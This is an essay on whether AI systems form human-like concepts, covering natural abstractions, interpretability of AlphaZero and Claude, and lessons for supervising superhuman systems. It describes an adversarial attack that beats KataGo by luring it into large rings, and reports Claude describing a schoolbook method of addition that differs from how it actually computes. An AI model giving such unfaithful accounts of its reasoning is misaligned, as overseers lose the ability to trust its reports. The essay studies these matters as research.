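Christiano and colleagues assumed a large mismatch because they wanted a method that would work however a network turned out. They feared that a method that worked on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They were not forecasting a mismatch, so the vault example is not evidence that machines have alien concepts. They thought it unlikely that humans would think in solid objects while an AI thought only in atoms. They worried more about messy differences that nobody could describe neatly, and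 noted that researchers could recognise some of the structure inside large language models but not a lot of it. They also found it plausible that AI would think in familiar concepts, but added that "we just really don't think we know enough to be confident".

They also did not assume cognitive closure. They imagined aliens giving us the program that runs our universe. Humanity might take tens of thousands of years to discover its rules alone, but if people had the code, they might find how it corresponds to everyday objects within a few years and see at once that the correspondence was right.

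### Information that survives a long journey

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, expected the mismatch between human and AI concepts to be small. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he proposed that the physical world favours certain concepts, and that most minds that have to predict it will end up with roughly the same ones.

The definition depends on what a system can tell us about things far away from it. Let *X* be the complete state of some system, down to its atoms, and let *Y* be something distant. A summary *f*(*X*) is a good abstraction if

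*P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*)).

In words, once someone knows the summary, the other details of *X* don't help them predict *Y*. One of Wentworth's examples is a gear, which contains an enormous number of atoms but affects the rest of a gearbox almost entirely through its angle of rotation. Another is a box of bouncing balls. Collisions soon scramble any information about where each ball started, so a distant observer can use only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box, which stay the same.

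In episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI safety, Wentworth described a result he called the telephone theorem, according to which information stays relevant over a long distance only if it is passed along almost perfectly. If people whisper a yes or a no down a line, and each has a 1 per cent chance of passing on the opposite of what they heard, the tenth listener gets the original answer right about 91 per cent of the time, the hundredth about 57 per cent, and the five-hundredth about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Most facts about a system are lost this way, and according to the hypothesis, our concepts describe the few that aren't.

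Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims that need different tests. The first, *abstractability*, is that short summaries of this kind exist for most physical systems, which researchers could check in a detailed simulation. The second, *human-compatibility*, is that these summaries are the concepts people use, so the simulation should yield things a person would recognise. The third, *convergence*, is that many kinds of mind learn these summaries. The test for this is to train different networks in a world whose abstractions researchers already know, then look for those abstractions inside the networks. Wentworth hoped eventually to build a "thermometer for abstractions" that anyone could point at a system to identify its natural concepts.

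He also argued from how children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits each, and a rule for spotting apples has to classify every one. Learning the rule by elimination would take about as many examples as there are images, but a baby needs one or two. Babies must therefore already favour certain groupings, and natural abstractions would explain which. This is good evidence that human learners have strong preferences, but weaker evidence that the preferences come from the world, because evolution might have given babies a bias that a machine would not share.

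The theorem supports abstractability best and human-compatibility least. Energy is a natural abstraction, one of the numbers that survive in the box of balls, yet for most of history nobody had the physicist's concept of it. A machine could find other natural abstractions that people lack. Distance also depends on a mind's purpose, since a chip designer needs details that make no difference to someone using a phone. Wentworth acknowledged on AXRP that a system could perform perfectly while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, so that everything in between looked like noise. He expected training to favour natural abstractions because they keep working when conditions change, but he had not yet proved this.

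In a comment on *The natural abstraction hypothesis: implications and evidence* (2021), Wentworth accepted that an AI might have concepts unfamiliar to humans, but he expected that humans could learn to use them. People who have never seen snow probably lack the concept, he wrote, but will recognise snow as a thing as soon as they are somewhere snowy. He expected the same of an AI's concepts, at least until machines were far above human level, with hardware so huge that an abstraction "literally can't fit in a human brain".

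If Wentworth is right, the separate-origin assumption matters much less. A machine that had never read a human sentence could still form the concepts of tree, gear and temperature, because it would be modelling the same world. Translating the predictor's model of the vault into human terms would also take only a short dictionary. In *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* (2022), Wentworth proposed finding the predictor's representation of the diamond by searching its model for natural abstractions.

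### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, expected networks to use familiar concepts only over part of the range of capability. Hubinger (2019) set out this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah, and warned that the account was Hubinger's own interpretation. Olah replied that it was "a pretty accurate description".

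Olah's curve shows how easy networks are to interpret as they become more capable. The simplest models are easy because anyone can read the few numbers in a straight-line fit. Slightly stronger models are confusing because they are too small to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. As networks approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like ours. Beyond that, Olah expected the concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien.

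His evidence was that better image-recognition networks had seemed easier to interpret. InceptionV1, for example, had clearer concepts than the older and weaker AlexNet. In a review of the post, Daniel Filan called this evidence weak. He argued that researchers did not yet know how the networks built these apparent concepts, and that when they searched without constraints for the image that most activated a given unit, they often got a bizarre picture that resembled nothing. He added that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. For example, humans easily understand human concepts, but neuroscientists cannot read them from the wiring of a brain.

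Olah's claim about the part of the curve beyond human level was milder than Vinge's. A reader asked where he would put AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned Go by playing against itself and was far stronger than any person. Olah called his answer "wild speculation". He thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. Further along the curve, he expected abstractions that would be extremely useful to anyone who absorbed them but would "take more and more effort to understand". His curve therefore shows learning becoming harder, with no point at which it becomes impossible. Hubinger suggested that the decline might disappear if AI systems helped people interpret the network.

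### "Utterly alien"

Yudkowsky did not expect to find familiar concepts even in existing systems. In point 33 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, he wrote that the AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use" and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. People could not read its enormous tables of numbers, he argued, and even if they could, they would very likely find little in them that translated into human thinking.

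Yudkowsky gave no separate argument for this, but his preceding point supplies one. He wrote that words are only the surface of human thought and that the parts underneath never appear in any training data. A network that learns from text therefore has to develop its own machinery for producing text. This is a good reason to expect unfamiliar machinery but a much weaker reason to expect unfamiliar concepts. A pocket calculator adds in binary and a child adds in columns of tens, but both add the same numbers, and an engineer can translate between the two methods. Yudkowsky also said that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking, in which case nobody could tell that its thinking was alien.

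His case against supervision doesn't depend on the claim. Elsewhere in the list he returns to the worry he had illustrated with the air conditioner, that people cannot check a plan that relies on facts they don't know. That could be true even if the machine used only familiar concepts, so evidence that networks use human concepts would refute point 33 but not this argument.

Wentworth later wrote in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that his best guess at the main difference between their expectations was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects alien ontologies "at least in the places which matter". The qualification makes the view harder to test, because a network might represent dogs and cars just as we do but represent honesty or harm, which a supervisor would care about much more, quite differently.

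### What each view predicts

| View | What researchers should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Networks of many designs share recognisable concepts, and people can learn the unfamiliar ones | Networks that predict the world equally well have little in common with one another or with us |
| Olah | Concepts are muddled in weak networks, clear and familiar near human level, and clear but strange beyond it | Concepts do not become clearer as networks approach human ability, or stay familiar far above it |
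| Yudkowsky | Most of what goes on inside even GPT-3 has no good human translation | Better tools translate a large part of it into human terms |
| Christiano and colleagues | No forecast about concepts, but a reporter trained on human judgements may learn to say what people would believe | A training method reliably produces a direct translator even when the ontologies differ greatly |

Researchers could test Yudkowsky's claim about GPT-3 on existing language models once they had good enough tools for interpreting them. These models could provide little evidence for choosing between Wentworth's view and Olah's, since both expected models near human level to use familiar concepts. To test where the two views differed, researchers had to study a machine far better than people at some task and find out whether people could learn the concepts it used.

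## What people learned from superhuman game players, 2016 to 2025

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The match's most famous move was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022), AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there.

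AlphaGo assigned a probability of about 1 in 10,000 to a human playing move 37. A random choice among the roughly 325 empty points would have picked it about thirty times as often. If that estimate is right, people missed the move because their training steered them away from it. But the estimate measures only how surprising the move was, and doesn't show how hard it was to follow.

Unlike AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, DeepMind's later program AlphaZero satisfied the separate-origin assumption. It learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. People gave it the rules and designed its network, but it had to find every idea about good play itself. If machines that develop apart from human culture end up with foreign concepts, AlphaZero should have many.

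### Reading human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates who will win from a given position and gives each possible move a probability, much as a strong player has a feeling about a position before calculating. The search then follows the most promising moves several turns ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, examined the network for ideas that chess players already have.

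They used a method called concept probing. Take mobility, which compares how freely the two sides' pieces can move. The researchers had a program that computes a mobility score for any position. They showed AlphaZero's network 100,000 positions from human games and recorded its activity at one layer, which comes to 16,384 numbers per position. They then looked for weights that turn those numbers into the mobility score:

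predicted score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

The *z*s are the recorded activity and the *w*s are the weights, most of which the method pushes to zero. Finally, the researchers tested the formula on 30,000 new positions. A score of 1 means the formula predicts the concept perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

The formula is deliberately simple, because a more powerful probe could compute mobility from the locations of the pieces, and its success would reveal nothing about AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues repeated the procedure at every layer, and on versions of the network saved at many points during its million training steps. As a check, they also tried to predict the concepts from the raw board, and to predict random numbers from the network. They took concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with handwritten rules for scoring such things as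 king safety and threats, and added 116 of their own.

The probes could read many of the concepts from the network, and many started to become readable at around training step 32,000. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which combines its separate scores, the probes' result ten layers into the network was above 0.75 from step 64,000 onwards. The probes could also read whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move.

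Material, roughly the total value of each side's pieces, came first, as it does for human beginners. At about training step 16,000, it began to account for the network's estimates of who would win. King safety, threats and mobility became important from about step 32,000. By step 128,000, the estimates implied values for the individual pieces close to those in ordinary chess books. Kramnik, who had not seen these results, reached a similar account by looking at games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He reported that the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material, and he thought the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in understanding king safety.

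Some concepts were hard to read at every layer, and a few gave results near zero in all of them. Most of these concepts concerned pawns, such as how many pawns stand on the same colour of square as a bishop. Pawns can stand in many places, and a method that pushes most weights to zero works poorly when information is spread over the whole board. Threats and material imbalance were readable in early layers but less so in later ones. The network may use these as intermediate steps and then discard them, or it may encode them in a form that a weighted sum misses. A low result is therefore poor evidence that AlphaZero lacks a concept. High results also need some caution, because a probe may detect something that often accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself.

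McGrath and colleagues looked at the twelve positions where the probe's prediction most exceeded Stockfish's score in White's favour. In all twelve, White could take Black's queen. This explains the gap, because Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore a capture in progress and leave its search to play out the exchange. AlphaZero's network itself has to account for the capture.

AlphaZero developed these concepts differently from humans. In nearly all recorded human games from before 1800, White begins by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players widened their choice of first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero began with all twenty possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Its choices also depended partly on chance. In two of four training runs, it came to answer one common opening most often with a defence that human experts had long underrated, and in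 the other two it most often chose the traditional reply.

These findings count strongly against the idea that a mind without human teachers would share none of our concepts. They also support Wentworth's claim that different minds modelling the same world arrive at similar ideas, at least when that world is as small as a chessboard. But the searches were for concepts humans already have, so they show very little about what else the systems learned.

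### Looking for concepts that humans lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas and teach them to people in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They published a revised account, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), in the journal PNAS.

The researchers first looked for signs that AlphaZero used ideas absent from human play. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and counted the independent patterns of activity each set produced. At one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and the human games 7,857, about 5 per cent fewer. The raw positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied than the human ones. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games lack, although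 the number of patterns is only a rough measure of the number of concepts.

To extract individual concepts, the researchers used AlphaZero's search. In any position the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. If there is an idea behind the preference, such as gaining space, some pattern in the network's activity should be stronger along the preferred line. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, one for each number in a layer, and looked for a list with as few non-zero weights as possible such that

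*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step of the two lines.

Here *z*⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and *z*⁻ is its activity along a rejected one. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching activity and adding the results. The inequality is reversed for plans to avoid something. Nobody had to name the concept in advance. To focus on advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

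This produced many candidates, including ideas that chess players already knew and quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The first test was whether one network could teach the concept to another. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. With the surviving concepts, fifty passes through a small set of examples could bring a student to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

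The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's list of weights from the main patterns in human games and from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first filter. Fewer than 2 per cent of candidates passed both filters.

The first filter limits what the study can show about the unteachability premise, because it would probably have removed any ideas of AlphaZero's that were too hard to teach, along with the quirks. So the experiment could show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not that they can learn all of them.

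### Four grandmasters

The pupils were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the strongest players in the world. Each studied three or four concepts, which varied from player to player. In the first phase they tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations. In the third they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

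Schut and colleagues published the scores without saying which player was which.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. If study made no difference and every change was equally likely to be up or down, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5 per cent of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but still a possible one.

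In a puzzle on one of the concepts, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defences of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a terrible trade, and come out better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" after seeing the calculations. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying it and solved two of four afterwards.

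Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining them in this kind of position was new. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it applies in which positions. Human players learn early to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it switches readily from one side of the board to the other. If Schut and colleagues are right, AlphaZero uses known concepts in many unfamiliar ways but has few concepts that are foreign in Vinge's sense.

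But the researchers warn that describing a new concept in words will make it sound like an old one, because the words already stand for old ideas. They could not say exactly what all the puzzles for a concept had in common. That leaves some room for the foreign-concepts premise, though whatever was foreign about the concepts did not stop the grandmasters from making progress. Their progress fits Olah's guess that AlphaGo Zero would have abstractions people lacked but could learn with effort.

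The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, from easier puzzles in the last phase, or from learning to expect strange-looking answers. Schut and colleagues thought the last effect was less likely in grandmasters, who look for unobvious moves all the time, but they could not rule it out.

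Other features of the test probably lowered the scores. The players had a fixed amount of time and no explanation in words, and they could not try a move to see how AlphaZero would answer it. In the last phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. One player who failed to learn a concept had considered the right pawn move but rejected it because the opponent could keep extra material, a kind of consideration to which AlphaZero gives less weight. Because the course was short and rather poor, failing it is weak evidence of what a grandmaster could learn in a year.

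### What Go professionals learned

Go professionals had years to study with superhuman programs. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee said that he had begun to doubt the moves he knew and that "I must study Go more". In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how professionals' play changed. They used KataGo, a freely available Go program far stronger than any human, to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo estimated how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with KataGo's preferred move.

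Professional play had improved comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo. Afterwards, the average move was better by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance. A player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so if the gains added up, they would come to about 18 points. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, a move that left known sequences was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it was about 0.09 points worse.

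Players may have improved partly by memorising the machines' moves without understanding them, but memorisation can't explain all of the improvement. Shin and colleagues found that the professionals' moves had improved even where they differed from KataGo's choice, as about 60 per cent did. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, and players can hardly have memorised those, because 99 per cent of games have diverged from every earlier game by move 21. Players also responded better after an opponent departed from the machine's recommended line.

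Shin and colleagues did not show that the programs caused the improvement, and other things about professional Go changed in those years. *Computers and chess masters* (2024), a study of elite chess players, summarises a natural experiment in Go that gives some evidence that the programs did. Go players doing military service in Korea had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The same paper cites another study, in which the improvement levelled off in less than two years and was larger among younger players. The levelling off could mean that players had learned most of what they could from these programs, or that they would need better teaching to go further.

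The machines' ideas may not have been very far from the ones players already had. Brinkmann and colleagues describe research that compared each move in three centuries of human games with the choice of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rose slowly long before such programs existed, then steeply after one became public in 2017. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the opening moves of 118,348 human games played between 1600 and 2024, and found that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in their distribution. Players have few sensible options at the start of the game, so this is compatible with the larger changes that Shin and colleagues found later in the game. Still, if the machines' ideas had been truly alien, professionals would probably have changed their openings more.

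One weakness of Shin and colleagues' measure is that it used KataGo to score professionals who had learned from KataGo or a program much like it. A player who copied one of KataGo's mistakes would have scored better for it, and KataGo did seriously misjudge at least one kind of position.

### The ring that KataGo could not see

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. During training, the program could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, and it used about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million possibilities before every move, which can take over an hour per move on good home equipment.

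The attacker is a bad Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The attacker wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then quietly surrounding the ring. In Go, connected stones stay on the board as long as at least one empty point touches the group, and the opponent captures all of them at once by filling the last such point. Beginners learn this in their first lesson. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the whole ring.

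A forum discussion, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), suggests a plausible cause. To count the empty points around a group, the network may pass a running total from stone to stone along the chain. This works in a line of stones, but in a large ring the total comes round again and the network counts the same points a second and third time. A group with three empty points left might then look as if it had nine. Large rings are so rare in normal games that training hardly ever penalised the error. David Wu, who created KataGo, pointed out in the same discussion that it consistently fails on problems with a large ring but solves similar ones without it.

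KataGo therefore had something that worked as the beginner's concept in almost every game but was not quite the same. This is a reason for caution about the probing results, because a probe for "this group is safe" would have scored very well on positions from ordinary games and could easily have missed the difference.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server. He even won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's plain-language account, calls the strategy simple enough to teach and reports a similar blind spot in several other superhuman programs. So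 a machine had found a winning idea that no human was known to have used in the three years since KataGo's release, and people learned it from examples.

Wu tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes two later attackers. The first beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65 per cent of games. Wu added examples of that attack to the training, but the second attacker used a bigger ring and won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version. According to the paper, humans would easily handle these shapes.

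These results are hard to reconcile with the ranking premise. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so the three can't be ranked on a single scale of Go strength. Vinge's comparisons with animals depend on the higher mind understanding everything the lower one does, and more. KataGo is far better than any human in most positions, but for several years it misjudged a kind of position that a novice can judge correctly.

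The lesson for supervision is mixed. People who understood the rules could easily see that KataGo was wrong once they were shown the right position. But professionals had used KataGo daily to check their own play without finding that position, and it took another program, built to search for such errors, to find it.

### Why a board game may be an easy case

The chess grandmasters' progress is direct evidence against the premise that superhuman concepts can't be taught to people, at least if the premise is meant to cover every such concept. The Go professionals' improvement strengthens that evidence, because there were many more of them and they had more time to learn. But chess and Go are favourable settings for this kind of teaching.

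People had studied chess and Go for centuries before machines surpassed human players. A grandmaster already knows a huge stock of patterns, so may need to learn only a little more to understand AlphaZero's ideas. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players for this reason, expecting that AlphaZero's concepts might be just within their reach. In a new branch of biology, there might be no one so well prepared to learn from a superhuman machine, because nobody would have built up a similar stock of patterns first.

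AlphaZero and its pupils also shared an ontology. They worked with the same pieces on the same 64 squares, under rules that neither could change. De Blanc's problem, in which a machine stops representing the things people care about, could not arise because the rules define what counts as a king and what counts as winning. A machine that studies the physical world has to form its own categories of objects.

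Even in chess, some superhuman results may contain no idea that people could learn. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the forced wins last hundreds of moves in which experts can find no plan. Computers found these wins by checking every possibility, so the reasoning is too long for a person to follow. The wins don't show that a computer has a concept that people can't understand. Schut and colleagues recognised that a machine may outdo people through computation alone, and they looked for the parts of AlphaZero's skill that came from something else.

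The players in these studies could also check whether they had learned anything. Go professionals could try a new idea in a game, see whether they won, and review each move with a program that was nearly always right. The grandmasters could compare their answers with AlphaZero's. A supervisor judging whether a machine's plan for an economy is sound will often have no trusted answer to check against, and may have only one chance to try the plan.

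## Whether trained networks form human concepts, 2019 to 2026

Networks that learn from photographs or text are a better test than AlphaZero of whether machines form concepts that people lack, because no rulebook defines what kinds of things exist in their data. Interpretability researchers, who study what the activity inside a network represents, can now interpret part of that activity in language models far stronger than GPT-3, which Yudkowsky called alien in 2022. Most of what they can interpret represents familiar ideas, but their methods find familiar ideas much more easily than unfamiliar ones, and much of the activity remains unexplained.

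### Translating Claude's activity into English

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, its state for a given token is a list of thousands of numbers called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system to translate the activations of Claude, Anthropic's language model, into English. The system has two parts, which both start as copies of Claude. The describer writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and the rebuilder has to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the describer when the reconstruction is close to the original.

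The researchers scored the result as

share explained = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt numbers) / (squared error from always guessing the average activation).

A perfect reconstruction would score 1 and a useless description 0. The system scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on three versions of Claude.

One test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with a man seeing a carrot and having to "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, the description of its activity already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, had the rebuilder turn both versions into numbers, and added the difference to Claude's activity. Claude then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time. So the activity contained something with roughly the same meaning as the English word, and Claude used it to plan the line.

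Yudkowsky expected very little inside such a model to translate into human thinking. If he were right, a few hundred words of English should not be enough to rebuild most of an activation. The reconstruction score fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, which suggests that the describer and rebuilder were not relying on a private code.

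A more serious doubt is that the rebuilder is a copy of Claude. Suppose Claude has a concept foreign to humans that becomes active whenever it reads about knots. The description "a text about knots" would activate the same concept in the rebuilder, and the numbers would match, but a person reading the description would learn nothing about the concept. The descriptions do sometimes quote Claude's input word for word. A high score therefore shows that English can trigger most of Claude's states, but not that it can express them.

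The descriptions also contained mistakes. One wrongly described a passage on Korean history as citing a particular chronicle. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about its details.

### The small part that works like words

Another Anthropic paper from 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks only for concepts that have a word. According to Anthropic's plain-language account, the method finds, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to use that word later. Researchers can then describe an activation as a mixture of about 25 of these patterns. These mixtures accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in Claude's activity.

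That seems to conflict with the score of 0.6 to 0.8, but a paragraph can convey things that a short list of words can't, such as that the next word has to be an adjective. The rebuilder can also fill in much more. The low figure still leaves open what the other 90 per cent does.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, Claude then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Claude evidently represents the language in at least two ways, one that it can report and reason with and another that it uses to write grammatically. The second has no word attached to it, although the language it represents is familiar to humans.

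Similarly, Claude has to track how many characters it has written to break lines of text at the right width, yet no number words appear among the patterns unless someone asks for the count. When the researchers looked at components of Claude's activity outside the word-like part, they found mostly syntax and bookkeeping. Most of the remainder may therefore be routine processing, like the processing that keeps a person balanced while they think about something else.

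The method can only name concepts that have a single token in Claude's vocabulary, so it cannot name the kind of concept that the foreign-concepts premise is about. Even "prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model will read, shows up as two separate words, "prompt" and "injection". A concept with no human name might show up as several loosely related words, or not at all.

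### Splitting activity into features

Before 2026, the main tool for finding concepts in language models was the sparse autoencoder. It addresses the old problem that some neurons, the individual units of a network, seem to do unrelated jobs. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

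A layer with only two neurons could keep track of three topics that rarely come up together by representing bridges as the direction (1, 0), Latin as (−0.5, 0.87) and rain as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three topics, so it is hard to interpret on its own. But anyone who knows the three directions can read an activation of (3, 0) as a strong signal for bridges.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without knowing the topics in advance. It approximates each activation *z* as

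*z* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction called a feature, each *a* is a non-negative number measuring how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Training makes the approximation as accurate as possible while keeping nearly all the *a*s at zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to say what they have in common.

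In 2024 Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, using up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and Japanese, and to photographs of it. When the researchers turned this feature up far beyond its normal range, Claude described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to errors in computer code, flattery and secrecy. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activations.

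The same study gives a good reason not to treat the rest as alien. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Boroughs are clearly a human concept, so the missing features show only that the tool was incomplete.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Knowing which concepts a network has doesn't explain how it uses them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, used diagrams called attribution graphs to trace how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another between a question and its answer. The researchers tested the graphs by changing features and observing the effects. They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs left out much of the computation.

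One of the successes was the sum 36 + 59, which Claude computes along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer, and the other determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate puts the sum somewhere from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range ending in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to add because correct sums helped it predict text. This is a bad sign for supervising machines by asking them to explain themselves, even when every concept is familiar.

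The method is easy to understand. Many people estimate a total and check its last digit, though they rarely combine the two to calculate it. The finding supports the distinction between unfamiliar mechanisms and unfamiliar concepts, which Yudkowsky blurred in his remark about GPT-3.

### Addition on a circle

A much smaller network had already learned a stranger way to add. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3; their version used 113 hours. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes their finding that the network turned each number into a rotation and combined the rotations using trigonometry.

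The 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 7 becomes 210. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, so it cannot simply add 240 and 210. It can use two identities from school trigonometry instead:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1, allowing for rounding.

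An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore repeats the calculation on other circles, where the hours go round at different speeds, and adds up the scores. With a second circle that turns five times as fast, the totals are:

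| Possible answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The correct answer now scores one point higher than its closest competitors. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each neuron in such a network ends up with a single speed, which depends on its random starting values, and together the neurons cover the speeds the network needs.

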